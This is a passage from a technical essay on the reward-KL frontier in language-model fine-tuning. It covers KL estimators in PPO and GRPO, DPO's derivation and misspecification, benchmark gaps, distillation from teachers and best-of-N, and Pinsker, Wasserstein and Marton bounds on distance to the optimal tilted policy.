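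K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

K3 is usually the less noisy of the two estimates. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that the choice between reward and loss matters even though both estimates are unbiased.

Changing the model's weights affects KL in two ways. It changes the KL estimate for any given text, and it changes which texts the model writes. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, while putting it in the reward captures only the second. For K1 the first effect averages to zero, so K1 gives the whole KL gradient when it is in the reward and, on average, none of it when it is in the loss.

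| Estimate | Placement | Average effect | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Penalises KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No penalty, only added noise | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Penalises KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable |

GRPO's usual penalty is therefore the swapped KL divergence, which has a different optimum. For a response of one token, the optimum is

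π(y) = λ π_ref(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, such a policy with a KL(π‖π_ref) of 0.426 nats has an expected reward of 0.317, compared with 0.319 on the frontier, so the wrong penalty does very little harm there. It could do more in long responses, because the loss version ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones.

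Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with both stable versions. At λ = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions with K1 in the reward than with the other version. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. These comparisons hold λ fixed rather than KL, so they show that K1 in the reward is the better default but not how much closer it gets to the frontier.

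### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO aims at the tilted policy without sampling any new responses. The derivation starts by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward:

r(x,y) = λ log [π_λ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer a response y_w to a response y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the probability is

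σ(λ log [π_λ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ log [π_λ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The reward has disappeared, leaving the policy as the only unknown. DPO replaces π_λ with the policy being trained, π_θ, and looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable. The loss is the average over comparisons of

−log σ(λ log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − λ log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]),

where y_w is now the response that people chose.

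In the three-response example, the best response has a reward of 0.820 and the middle one 0.164, so people prefer the best to the middle one 66% of the time. With λ = 0.336, DPO matches that figure by multiplying the odds of the best response against the middle one by exp(0.656/0.336), or about 7. The odds rise from 0.05 : 0.2 to 0.340 : 0.193, as in the tilted policy.

For this to work in general, people's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards fits. The comparisons also have to link all the responses that matter. If people compared only the best and middle responses in the example, the loss would fix only the ratio of their probabilities, so a policy could minimise the loss and still give the worst response nearly all the time. Finally, the network has to be able to represent the tilted policy.

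### When the network cannot represent the target

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study what happens when the network can't represent the tilted policy. Every policy implies a reward function, λ log(π/π_ref), but a network with a limited number of weights can imply only some reward functions. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices are closest to people's real choices, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the network can imply the true reward, DPO finds the tilted policy. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs people compared.

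Their example, with λ = 1, has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each a probability of ⅓. The network has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so it can't raise the probabilities of the first two responses together. Suppose every comparison is between the first response and the third. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this exactly by setting θ = 1.

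| Policy | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 | 0 |
| DPO, θ = 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 | 0.266 |
| Same network, θ = −1 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | 2.42 | 0.266 |
| Tilted policy | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 2.58 | 0.266 |

DPO has moved the policy 0.266 nats from the reference and made it worse. Maximising the penalised reward directly, with the same network, would give a θ very close to −1. The network's limits account for 0.16 of the shortfall from the frontier, and DPO's value of θ accounts for the other 0.57. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser would help. If people had compared the first and second responses instead, DPO would have given θ = −½ and raised the expected reward to 2.20.

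A real language model has billions of weights but vastly more possible responses, so some mismatch is likely, though it is harder to say how much it matters. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each training comparison two extra adjustable numbers to absorb the part of the reward that the network can't represent. After training on general preference data, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose from 25% to 27% with DPO and to 39% with AuxDPO. The difference between the methods is large, but exam accuracy is only indirect evidence about reward at a given KL.

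### Does the reference policy have to agree with people?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the tilted policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This isn't guaranteed, because

log [π_λ(y_w|x)/π_λ(y_l|x)] = log [π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] + [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/λ.

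If the reference strongly favours the rejected response, the reward term may be too small to reverse the order. In the three-response example at λ = 0.336, the reference contributes −2.71 to the log-odds of the best response over the worst, and the reward contributes 2.39. The sum is negative, so the tilted policy still produces the worst response more often (0.466 against 0.340). Yang, Zhang and colleagues say that RLHF would stop there, while DPO would keep raising the probability of the best response.

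Whether DPO reaches the same frontier depends on the labels and has little to do with the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the best response to the worst 69% of the time. If the labels match that proportion, the DPO loss has its minimum exactly at the tilted policy's odds. If people compared the pair only once and the best response won, the loss keeps falling as the odds of that response grow without limit. This happens even if the reference already favours the best response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the tilted policy favours, and the theorem by Gopalan and colleagues doesn't require it to favour a particular one. The problem is that preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, which makes uncertain preferences look certain.

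For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with λ = 0.1, the proposed condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. This failure rate is less alarming than it sounds because the reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference's log odds had a standard deviation of 47. Much of that spread probably comes from length, since every extra token makes a response less probable, regardless of its quality.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also deliberately worsened the reference by training it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. DPO then reached a length-adjusted win rate of 17%, against 28% for their alternative, which adds a margin to the loss so that training pushes harder towards preferred responses. The margin is useful if the reference is bad, but it doesn't bring the policy closer to the frontier. The tilted policy keeps the reference's faults, so a method that avoids them has a different target.

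### The measured gap

In the benchmark by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well below the estimated frontier at every KL tested. The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the KL range that the estimated frontier covers.

| Method | Safety, Zephyr-7B | Share of frontier's maximum | Summaries, Pythia-1B | Share of frontier's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
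| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The percentages compare the highest points of the curves, which may occur at different KLs. The PPO figure for summaries comes from a run so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left it out of their main plot. They plotted a different run there, which peaked at 0.187.

The results come from a sweep of 92 training runs, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the differences between methods. On the safety task, GRPO's gains varied little across settings, from 1.89 to 2.12 in 13 runs, while PPO's ranged from 0.92 to 2.08 and DPO's from 0.51 to 1.69. The search for DPO settings may still have been too narrow. DPO's best safety run used the lowest λ and the lowest learning rate in the sweep, and its best summary run used the highest of both, so better settings could lie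 outside the grid for both tasks.

The sweep is inconclusive about whether PPO or GRPO is better. GRPO reached higher peak rewards, but when Monteiro Paes and colleagues reran both methods with five random seeds, PPO had the larger area under the reward-KL curve for every seed on both tasks.

DPO was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on human preference pairs, while the plot measures scores from a reward model trained on such pairs. The reward model captures those preferences imperfectly, so even a perfect DPO run would optimize a slightly different reward and would normally land below this frontier. DPO's gap from the frontier therefore reflects both its failure to reach its own optimum and the difference between the two rewards.

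### Why training falls short

Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest two causes, too few samples per prompt and badly calibrated rewards, but test neither. All but one GRPO run drew between 4 and 16 responses per prompt, compared with up to 10,000 for best-of-N. If the reference model produces an excellent response once in 10,000 draws, a group of 16 contains one about 0.16% of the time, so training can seldom reinforce it.

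The exception was a safety run with 64 responses per prompt, which gained 2.083, compared with 2.066 for an otherwise identical run with 16. This is at most weak evidence against the explanation, because 64 is far below 10,000 and ordinary variation could easily hide a real effect. Two other runs with the same listed settings as each other gained 2.104 and 1.909.

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) calibrate rewards in *InfAlign* by rescaling each response's score to its probability of beating a fresh response from the reference, which is its percentile for that prompt. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model whose scores ran from 0 to 1. The scores differed from the percentiles by 0.22 on average, and the pattern of errors varied by prompt. Correcting the scores separately for each prompt reduced the average difference to 0.02.

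Balashankar and colleagues then trained with PPO after a simpler correction, rescaling the rewards so that the median reference response to each prompt scores 0.5. This gave higher win rates at the same KL, but win rate is the average of the calibrated reward, so PPO was now being trained on almost exactly the quantity used to judge it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite the work as showing that calibration can close the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N. For the original reward, however, calibration moves the target away from the frontier, because a policy can have a near-optimal win rate and a reward well below the optimum, as best-of-4 does in the three-response example. Calibration could still help a real run by preventing prompts with unusually large reward differences from dominating the updates, but Balashankar and colleagues do not test whether it improves expected reward.

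Biased KL gradients are unlikely to be the main cause. PPO normally puts the K1 estimator in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, and it fell at least as far short as GRPO at its peak.

The remaining explanation is the network itself. The frontier allows a separate, freely chosen distribution for every prompt, whereas a trained policy has to produce all of them from one set of weights. On new prompts, the policy also has to produce high-reward responses without using the reward model, while best-of-N uses it to score samples for each prompt it answers. This difference seems at least as important as the number of samples, and it would persist even with a perfect optimiser. One way to separate the two effects would be to train a model on a single prompt and measure how much of the gap remains.

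Monteiro Paes and colleagues call the gap a structural limitation of these methods. With a correct KL penalty, PPO's target policy is on the frontier, so if the limitation is structural, it comes from the sampling and the network rather than the objective.

### What this implies for larger models

The 23% to 45% shortfalls were measured on two small models from 2023, so they are not reliable estimates for a leading model of 2026. The gap could well shrink, because a larger network can represent more policies and a large laboratory can use more samples and train for longer. But harder tasks also have longer responses and rarer successes, which could widen it. The benchmark still shows that these methods can miss the frontier by a wide margin after reasonable tuning.

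Repeating the measurement on a heavily trained model would also be hard, because the number of samples needed to estimate the frontier grows quickly with KL.

### Policies trained without a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, where a program checks the answers, some researchers, such as Shenfeld and colleagues, leave out the KL penalty that GRPO's standard loss includes. Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of λ gave better scores on mathematics, which is a reason to drop the penalty.

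Large training runs often generate text and update weights at the same time, so the model learns from responses written by an older version of itself. Shah and colleagues also found that such training was unstable without a KL penalty, and that using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it. They note that regularly resetting the reference policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

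A policy trained without a KL penalty against the reference can still be plotted by measuring its expected reward and its KL from the reference after training. It can even lie on the frontier. If each update is the exact optimum for a KL penalty against the previous round's policy, as in the exact version of the loop in Adaptive Agents, the run moves along the frontier, and the developer chooses the KL by deciding when to stop. PPO's limit on each round is a crude version of this per-round penalty.

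Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective keeps KL low if training continues until the reward can't rise any further. Suppose the reference solves a problem 20% of the time. The policy that keeps only the reference's correct responses, in their original proportions, always succeeds and has a KL of 1.61 nats. A policy that always writes one particular correct solution, to which the reference gave a probability of 0.001, also always succeeds but has a KL of 6.91 nats. Both policies have the same objective value, although only the first is on the rising part of the frontier.

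## Where does distillation fall on the frontier?

A developer can plot a distilled student's reward and KL like those of any other policy. It is less obvious why the point should lie near the frontier, because the training loss only compares the student with a teacher and contains neither the reward nor the reference policy.

### The reward implied by a teacher

Let T(y|x) be the teacher's probability for a response. On-policy distillation minimises KL(π‖T), the average of log(π/T) over the student's own responses. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

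KL(π‖T) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[log(T/π_ref)].

Minimising the left side therefore maximises the penalised objective with λ = 1 and a reward of log(T/π_ref), as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher*. The tilted policy for this reward is π_ref · T/π_ref, which equals T. The derivation works with any reference that gives every response some probability, because the reference cancels.

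So every teacher, however bad, lies on the frontier for its own implied reward. If a teacher flatters users more than the reference does, flattery has a high implied reward. To be informative about a reward r that people care about, the implied reward must come from a teacher that is close to a tilted policy for r. For an exact tilted policy with penalty λ_T, the implied reward is r/λ_T minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, which is the relation behind DPO. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this relation in the other direction, to recover a reward from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning.

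In the three-response example, the tilted policy at λ = 0.336 has implied rewards of −0.47, −0.03 and 1.92, each equal to the true reward divided by λ, minus 0.52. Under best-of-4, the middle response's implied reward is almost as high as the best response's. A perfect student of the tilted policy therefore has a reward of 0.318, while a perfect student of best-of-4 has a reward of only 0.239 at the same KL of 0.425 nats.

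Developers can also multiply the implied reward by a weight w. The optimum is then proportional to T^w · π_ref^(1−w), so a weight above 1 pushes the student past the teacher. If the teacher is a tilted policy, the new target is too, with λ = λ_T/w, and a weight above 1 puts it further along the same frontier. In the example, w = 1.25 moves the target to a reward of 0.423 at 0.776 nats.

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model and a teacher trained from it with GRPO. On four mathematics competitions, the teacher averaged 46.0%, an ordinary student averaged 46.5%, and a student trained with w = 1.25 averaged 48.0%. Training the teacher for another 100 steps raised its average only to 46.9%. But w = 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores. *REOPD* (2026) also warns that a uniform weight can amplify extreme peaks in the implied reward. The gain at w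 = 1.25 may just mean that the student moved further along the curve, since accuracy doesn't measure the student's KL.

### Two directions of KL

Supervised training on a teacher's text minimises KL(T‖π), usually called the forward KL, while on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖T). Both have the same optimum if the student can represent the teacher, but otherwise they can produce very different students.

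Suppose a prompt asks for two words, both in English or both in French. The reward is 1 if the languages match and 0 otherwise. The reference picks each word's language at random. The teacher is the tilted policy with λ = 0.218, and its two words are almost always in the same language. The student is too simple to let the second word depend on the first.

| Policy | Both English | Both French | Mixed | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
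|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.637 |
| Forward-KL student | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Reverse-KL student | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 1.265 |

The forward KL makes the student match the teacher's word frequencies in each position. These are half English and half French, so the student learns nothing useful. The reverse KL heavily penalises mixed answers, which the teacher rarely gives, so the student avoids them by dropping one language (either works equally well). This student gets nearly the teacher's reward but uses twice the KL, while a policy on the frontier could earn the full reward with 0.693 nats.

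A real language model can easily keep to one language, but a small student may be unable to copy subtler patterns in a large teacher's text. Some methods use a compromise, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both the teacher and the student with the average of the two. *DRIFT* (2026) prefers it partly because a student trained with the forward KL may keep giving probability to behaviour in which the teacher has little confidence.

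### Training on best-of-N outputs

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N is itself a tilted policy for a different reward. When rewards vary continuously, that reward is log F(y), the log of the response's percentile among reference responses, and the penalty is λ = 1/(N−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. A model distilled from best-of-N is therefore also near the frontier on ordinary reward distributions, and it is also unaffected by the size of reward differences.

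Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model to imitate best-of-8 sampling. Training on the forward KL alone raised the reward percentiles less than training on the reverse KL did. An equal mixture of the two raised them about as much as the reverse KL and brought the model close to best-of-8 as measured by either KL.

Repeating best-of-2 also avoids the need to draw large samples. The best of two best-of-2 responses is a best-of-4 response, so ten exact rounds of distillation would give best-of-1,024. About 30 rounds would reach a KL of 20 nats, far beyond what direct sampling can practically reach. In practice, each round adds imitation error, and later rounds build on it. Still, on Gemma 7B the repeated method earned more reward at a given KL than a standard policy-gradient algorithm with any of four KL penalties. Google used the method to train Gemma 1.1. The comparison didn't include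 an estimate of the frontier, so the method's distance from it is unknown.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, used only the reverse KL. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then identified the fine-tuned models that no other fine-tuned model beat on both reward and KL. Their method produced 50% of these models, PPO 33%, DPO 10% and BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, 7%. Best-of-N itself still did better than all of them. These percentages don't measure the size of the gaps, and a method can raise its share by producing many similar models.

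Plain supervised training on best-of-N outputs did badly in the same experiment because the student drifted too far from the reference. In the two-language example, by contrast, forward KL left the student at the reference. Overfitting could explain the drift, since a finite set of winning answers contains no information about how likely the reference was to produce them.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes two later approaches. WIND repeats best-of-N distillation until the policy reaches an equilibrium. Inference-aware fine-tuning trains the underlying model so that the response selected by best-of-N is good. It still runs best-of-N at deployment, so it does not save computation as distillation does.

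### A teacher from another model

A stronger teacher can't raise the frontier, which depends only on the reward and the student's reference policy. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a student that always solves it must be at least 13.8 nats from the reference, regardless of the teacher. But a teacher can show the student a solution that would take about a million samples from the reference to find.

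Imitating a different model can also raise KL by copying habits that earn no reward. Suppose the reference writes "therefore" 90% of the time and "hence" 10%, and the teacher does the reverse. Copying the teacher's preference adds 1.76 nats of KL, and copying 20 such independent habits adds 35. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) treats the distillation of a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion one as a high-KL problem. The choice of divergence had made little practical difference in training close to the reference, but in distillation, training with one incorrect gradient estimator made little progress towards the teacher.

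The gains can still be large. Yang, Liu and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student. The teacher averaged 59.7% on the mathematics competitions, and the student began at 15.4%. Supervised training on the teacher's text raised the student's average to 35.1%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 42.6%.

A student can avoid copying a teacher's irrelevant habits by learning only the change that reinforcement learning made to the teacher. Direct on-policy distillation uses log(T/T_ref) as the reward, where T_ref is the teacher before that training, and penalises the student's KL from its own starting model with a coefficient α. If the teacher is exactly the tilted policy of T_ref with penalty λ_T, the student's target is the tilted policy of its own starting model with λ = αλ_T. That target is on the student's frontier even if the two models have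 very different styles. The method requires access to T_ref.

On-policy distillation also has trouble teaching a student solutions that the student never writes itself. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on competition problems from 20.9% to 37.1%. But after extra sampling and manual checks, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The original model had solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained student solved 65. The student had become much more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

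With another pair of models, training collapsed. The student hit the length limit in 99.4% of its responses and repeated itself severely in 38%, compared with 2.1% and 0% for its teacher. Even before training, the teacher had assigned higher token probabilities to the student's long, repetitive responses than to its better ones. The collapse need not contradict the derivation, in which the only optimum is the teacher, because Cui and colleagues, like most developers, used an approximate update that scores each token given the text so far and ignores its effect on later text. Once a passage has begun to repeat, a teacher may also predict more repetition, in which case the update does little to discourage it. Excluding responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%.

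### Learning from filtered samples

A model can also be its own teacher if something filters its responses. The stochastic Blahut-Arimoto loop from Adaptive Agents works as follows, with a large penalty λ₀ for each round:

1. Draw a response y from the current model.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/λ₀), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draw again.
3. After collecting a batch of accepted responses, check whether they would all pass the same test at a smaller target λ. If so, stop.
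4. Otherwise, fine-tune the model on the batch and return to step 1.

In the three-response example with λ₀ = 1, the acceptance probabilities are 0.45, 0.52 and 1, so about 49% of draws from the reference are accepted. The accepted responses follow exactly the tilted policy at λ = 1. With exact fine-tuning, round k gives the tilted policy at λ = 1/k.

Small steps keep the acceptance rate high. But if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model never finds a correct answer, the loop has nothing to reinforce. With graded rewards, partial successes can lead towards better responses.

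The stopping rule also makes the loop run too long. With a target of λ = ⅓, three exact rounds reach the target policy. But that policy often gives poor responses, so the chance that 20 of its responses all pass the test is less than one in a million. The loop would typically run for about eight rounds, by which time the model gives the best response 96% of the time. Counting rounds would be a more accurate stopping rule.

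*HDPO* (Ding, 2026) addresses mathematics problems on which all 16 of a model's attempts fail, leaving GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. For these problems, HDPO puts the correct answer in the prompt, samples new solutions, and keeps those that pass the checker. It then trains the model to match the token probabilities from those solutions without seeing the answer.

Ding proves that keeping only correct samples gives the tilted policy in the limit as λ goes to 0. But here the samples come from the model that has seen the answer, so the target is on that model's frontier and may be far below the original model's frontier. For example, a model that knows the answer might write a weak argument that ends with it, and a checker that tests only the final answer would accept the argument.

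Ding also gives an upper bound on the divergence between the models with and without the answer, and shows that a separate teacher adds another term to it. The bound is therefore tighter for self-distillation, but this doesn't prove the actual divergence is always smaller.

In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small distillation weight raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 82.3% to 82.7%, or nine more problems out of 2,048. A larger weight raised it to 84.0% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 65.2% to 63.0%. Ding set the KL penalty to zero in these runs.

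### The guarantees in *Beyond RLHF*

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves how quickly a form of distillation approaches its target as preference data accumulate. It assumes an ideal policy π\* such that people prefer response a to response b with probability

π\*(a)^γ / (π\*(a)^γ + π\*(b)^γ).

In preference distillation, a reward model learns these probabilities from comparisons, and the policy learns to reproduce them for pairs of responses. With n comparisons, the result π̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

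average KL(π\*‖π̂) ≤ constant · (C/γ²) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Here |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and C measures how poorly the comparison data cover the responses that are likely under π\*. Doubling the data halves the bound. If a stronger model writes the responses used for distillation, a smaller value can replace C in the main term, but this adds a separate term for the reward model's error.

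The theorem assumes that the network can represent π\*, which excludes the kind of error in the two-language example. Its hidden constant can also grow exponentially with the range of rewards. More importantly for the frontier, the proof has no KL penalty, and π\* needn't be a tilted version of the reference. The guarantee therefore concerns distance from an ideal policy and doesn't bound the reward at a given KL.

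In experiments on summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter model, preference distillation had a reward of 7.66 at a divergence of 29.1 nats, while RLHF had a reward of 7.85 at 24.4 nats. RLHF had higher reward and lower divergence, but GPT-4 preferred the distilled model's summaries to human references slightly more often (an 83.9% win rate, compared with 82.0% for RLHF).

### One draw per answer

The practical advantage of distilling best-of-N is that, after a one-time training cost, each answer takes one generation and no reward-model scores.

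Imitation error offsets part of this saving. When the teacher is the tilted policy π_λ, a student π scores lower than the teacher on the penalised objective by exactly λ · KL(π‖π_λ). This gap is 0.148 for the reverse-KL student in the two-language example. Most of it comes from extra KL, because the student's reward is only 0.012 below the teacher's. In a summarisation test by Amini and colleagues, best-of-100 had higher average rewards than its distilled version at every sampling temperature, although the distilled version came closer to it than the other fine-tuned models did.

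A student does not always do worse than best-of-N. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues) compares supervised training on good outputs with best-of-N using a learned reward model, on the artificial task of generating bit strings. If the model being trained can represent the target, supervised training needs less data than best-of-N as responses get longer. If it can't, either method may do better, depending on how the assumption fails.

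## Is a policy near the frontier also near the optimal policy?

A policy near the rising part of the frontier must also be near the tilted policy, which is the only policy that reaches each point there. How near depends on the frontier gap ε and the frontier's slope λ. Well below the frontier, two policies with the same reward and KL divergence can have almost nothing in common.

### An exact formula for the distance

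Rearranging the identity behind the tilted policy's optimality gives, for any policy π and any λ,

λ KL(π‖π_λ) = λ log Z − (E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π_ref)).

The right-hand side is the amount of the penalised objective that π loses against the optimum. Writing out the tilted policy's own score in place of λ log Z gives

KL(π‖π_λ) = (E_λ[r] − E_π[r])/λ + KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_λ‖π_ref).

Now choose λ so that π and the tilted policy are equally far from the reference. The last two terms cancel, the reward difference is the frontier gap, and

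KL(π‖π_λ) = ε/λ.

Yang and colleagues prove this as an inequality, which also covers policies that don't use their whole KL budget. If a policy's KL is at most Δ and its reward is within ε of the best available at Δ, its divergence from the optimal policy is at most ε/λ.

In the three-response example, best-of-4 has a reward of 0.239 at 0.425 nats, where the frontier's reward is 0.318 and λ is 0.336. The gap is 0.079, so the formula gives a divergence of 0.236 nats. Computing the divergence directly from the two sets of probabilities gives the same answer, with the three responses contributing −0.123, 0.472 and −0.113.

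One can also measure the gap horizontally, as the KL that π uses beyond what its reward requires. If the tilted policy π_λ has the same reward as π, the reward term disappears instead, and KL(π‖π_λ) equals this excess. A tilted policy can reach best-of-4's reward of 0.239 with a KL of only 0.213 nats, about 0.21 nats less than best-of-4 uses. Best-of-4's divergence from that policy is therefore about 0.21 nats, and its divergence from every other tilted policy is larger.

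### From reward to total variation

Combining the formula with Pinsker's inequality gives

TV(π, π_λ) ≤ √(ε/(2λ)).

For best-of-4, the bound on total variation from the tilted policy is 0.344. The true value is 0.305, because best-of-4 gives the middle response 49.8% of the time and the tilted policy gives it 19.3% of the time.

Because of the square root, this bound guarantees a small total variation only when the frontier gap is much smaller. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.02 at λ = 0.336, the gap has to be below 0.00027, which is about a thousandth of the 0.232 that the tilted policy gains. Such a small gap is difficult to measure, because even with 10,000 samples, the estimate of the frontier in this example has a standard error of about 0.006. A policy that seems to lie exactly on the frontier could easily have a true gap of 0.006, which is compatible with a total variation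 of 0.09.

The gaps that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured for trained policies are much larger. On their safety task, a GRPO policy at 9.14 nats, where the estimated frontier reaches 2.764, would have a gap of at least 0.65. Because the frontier is concave, its slope there is at most 2.764/9.14, or 0.30, so the policy would be at least 2.1 nats from the tilted policy. Pinsker's bound on the total variation distance between them would then exceed 1, the maximum possible distance. The policies might still be similar, but we can't tell from their rewards. For now, the formula is more informative about best-of-N than about reinforcement learning.

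### Allowing for similar responses

Total variation treats two responses that differ only by a comma as completely different. Wasserstein distances take similarity into account through a chosen distance d(y,y′) between responses. A coupling is a way of drawing pairs of responses so that the first follows one policy and the second follows the other. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average d over all couplings. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015) compares it to the least work needed to reshape a pile of sand, where d is the work of moving one grain. A related distance, W₂, squares d before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so it is never smaller than W₁.

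If d is 1 for any two different responses, W₁ is the total variation. Suppose instead that d is the difference in reward. Turning best-of-4 into the tilted policy then means moving a probability of 0.150 from the middle response to the worst, over a distance of 0.148, and 0.155 from the middle to the best, over a distance of 0.656. Multiplying each probability by its distance and adding the results gives a W₁ of 0.124. The frontier gap is only 0.079 because the first move lowers the average reward and the second raises it.

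*Concentration of Measure without Independence* (Kontorovich and Raginsky, 2016) restates an equivalent definition of W₁, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula. W₁ is the largest difference between the two policies' average scores, over all ways of scoring responses in which any two responses' scores differ by no more than the distance between them. A small W₁ therefore guarantees that the policies have similar averages for every property that changes gradually as the text changes, including properties nobody has thought to measure.

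If no two responses are more than D apart, then

W₁(π, π_λ) ≤ D · TV(π, π_λ) ≤ D √(ε/(2λ)).

This holds for any kind of text and needs no assumption about either policy. For example, if d is the fraction of tokens that differ, D is 1.

The Bobkov-Götze theorem identifies when a tighter bound of this form is possible. The inequality

W₁(π, π_λ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖π_λ))

holds for every π exactly when all the scores f are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the tilted policy. The square-root bound on reward gain needed a similar condition, but only for the reward and under the reference policy. Here it has to hold for every gradually changing score. For a bounded distance, σ = D/2 always works and gives the previous bound again. Justifying a smaller σ would require knowing how the tilted policy's responses are spread out, which is hard to establish for a policy that nobody can sample from directly.

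Talagrand's inequality is stronger. If the target is a standard normal distribution and d is Euclidean distance, then W₂ ≤ √(2 KL), regardless of the number of dimensions. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, note that the bound is sharp, since changing only the normal distribution's mean gives equality.

An inequality like this can't hold for text, though it would be very useful for long responses. Gozlan, Roberto and colleagues (2014), in *Kantorovich duality for general transport costs and applications*, explain that in a discrete space it fails for every distribution except one that puts all its probability on a single point. Two equally likely responses at distance 1 show why. Moving one percentage point of probability between them makes W₂² equal to 0.01, but the KL is only 0.0002 nats, so the ratio is 50. If the move is ten times smaller, the ratio is 500,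 and it keeps growing as the move shrinks, so no constant covers every case. Replacing responses with embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) wouldn't help, because a finite set of responses still gives separate points.

### Marton's inequality and dependent tokens

Katalin Marton discovered in 1986 that transportation inequalities imply concentration of measure, the tendency of functions of many variables to stay near their averages. Gozlan and Léonard say that the work came from information theory and that analysts and probabilists didn't notice it for ten years. Its version for sequences looks almost ideal for language models. Let d be the number of positions at which two responses of n tokens differ. If the tokens are independent under π_λ, then for every π

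W₁(π, π_λ) ≤ √(n · KL(π‖π_λ)/2).

The general bound, with D = n, is √n times as large as Marton's. For 500 tokens and a KL of 0.236 nats, the general bound allows up to 172 tokens to differ on average, while Marton's allows fewer than 8.

The proof builds a coupling one token at a time:

1. Split the total KL into one contribution for each token, given the tokens before it.
2. At each position, draw the two tokens so that they agree as often as possible. By Pinsker's inequality, they differ with a probability of at most √(KLᵢ/2), where KLᵢ is that position's contribution given what π has written so far.
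3. Add up these probabilities. For a fixed total KL, the sum is largest when the contributions are equal, which gives the bound.

Step 2 relies on each token being independent of the earlier ones under π_λ. Two responses that differ in an early token then still have the same target distribution for the next token. In real text, that distribution depends on the earlier tokens, so an early difference changes it.

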